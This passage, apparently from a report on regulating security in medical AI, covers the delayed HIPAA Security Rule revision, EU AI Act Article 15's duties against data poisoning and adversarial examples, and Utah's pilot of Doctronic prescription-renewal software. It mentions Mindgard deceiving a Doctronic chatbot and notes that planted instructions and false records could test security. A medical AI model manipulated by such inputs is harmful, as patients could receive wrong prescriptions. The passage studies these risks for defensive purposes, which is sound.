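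A revision proposed in January 2025 would remove most of this flexibility. It would also require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards". The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) criticises this phrase because the proposal names no such standards. The change would be large for hospitals that send scans unencrypted.

The revision is not law. The government had expected to finish it in May 2026 but now projects July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) adds that such dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule stays in force. Suppliers may mention to buyers a new HIPAA rule from November 2026, but that is a separate rule, mainly about patients' access to their records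 and the sharing of information between those who care for them (Hellman, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, 2026).

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further than any of the American texts. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark, so its effect will depend largely on technical standards and the assessors who apply them.

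Under the EU AI Act as adopted, an AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is the case for most diagnostic software. One assessment covers both laws. Device law already requires makers to develop software with information security in mind and to state the security measures the software needs, but it doesn't mention attacks on models.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. If a contract runs past 2028, it should include the Article 15 measures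 so that the hospital gets them whatever happens to the law.

### Utah's sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a government waives some of its rules so that a company can try out a product under supervision. Utah waived its rules on unprofessional conduct so that Doctronic's software could renew prescriptions. (The company says this software is separate from the public chatbot that Mindgard deceived.)

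The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) describes a 12-month, three-phase pilot of Doctronic's software for renewing prescriptions. Physicians review every renewal in the first phase and 5% to 10% in the last. Doctronic must report monthly and carry malpractice insurance, and its software can't renew controlled or injectable drugs.

Doctronic's main evidence of safety was that its AI had matched clinicians' treatment plans in all but four of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%). With a sample of this size, the true mismatch rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. As far as the published accounts show, nobody was trying to deceive the software in these cases, so the comparison is no evidence about attacks.

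Reviewing a random sample is weak protection against rare errors. If ten renewals in a month are wrong and physicians review a random 5%, they have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If they review 10%, the chance is 65%. They would do better to review renewals in which something has changed, such as a new drug, a new diagnosis or an unusual message from the patient, plus a small random sample for problems nobody anticipated.

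It is also unclear whether Utah has the authority to run the pilot. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the software meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. When Bressman wrote in April, the FDA had not commented publicly, and a bill in Congress to let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval was still in committee. Bressman prefers national licensing, with competence tests before an AI system starts work and continued checks afterwards. That would suit a system that does many of a doctor's tasks, but a licensing exam would test security only if it included planted instructions and false records.
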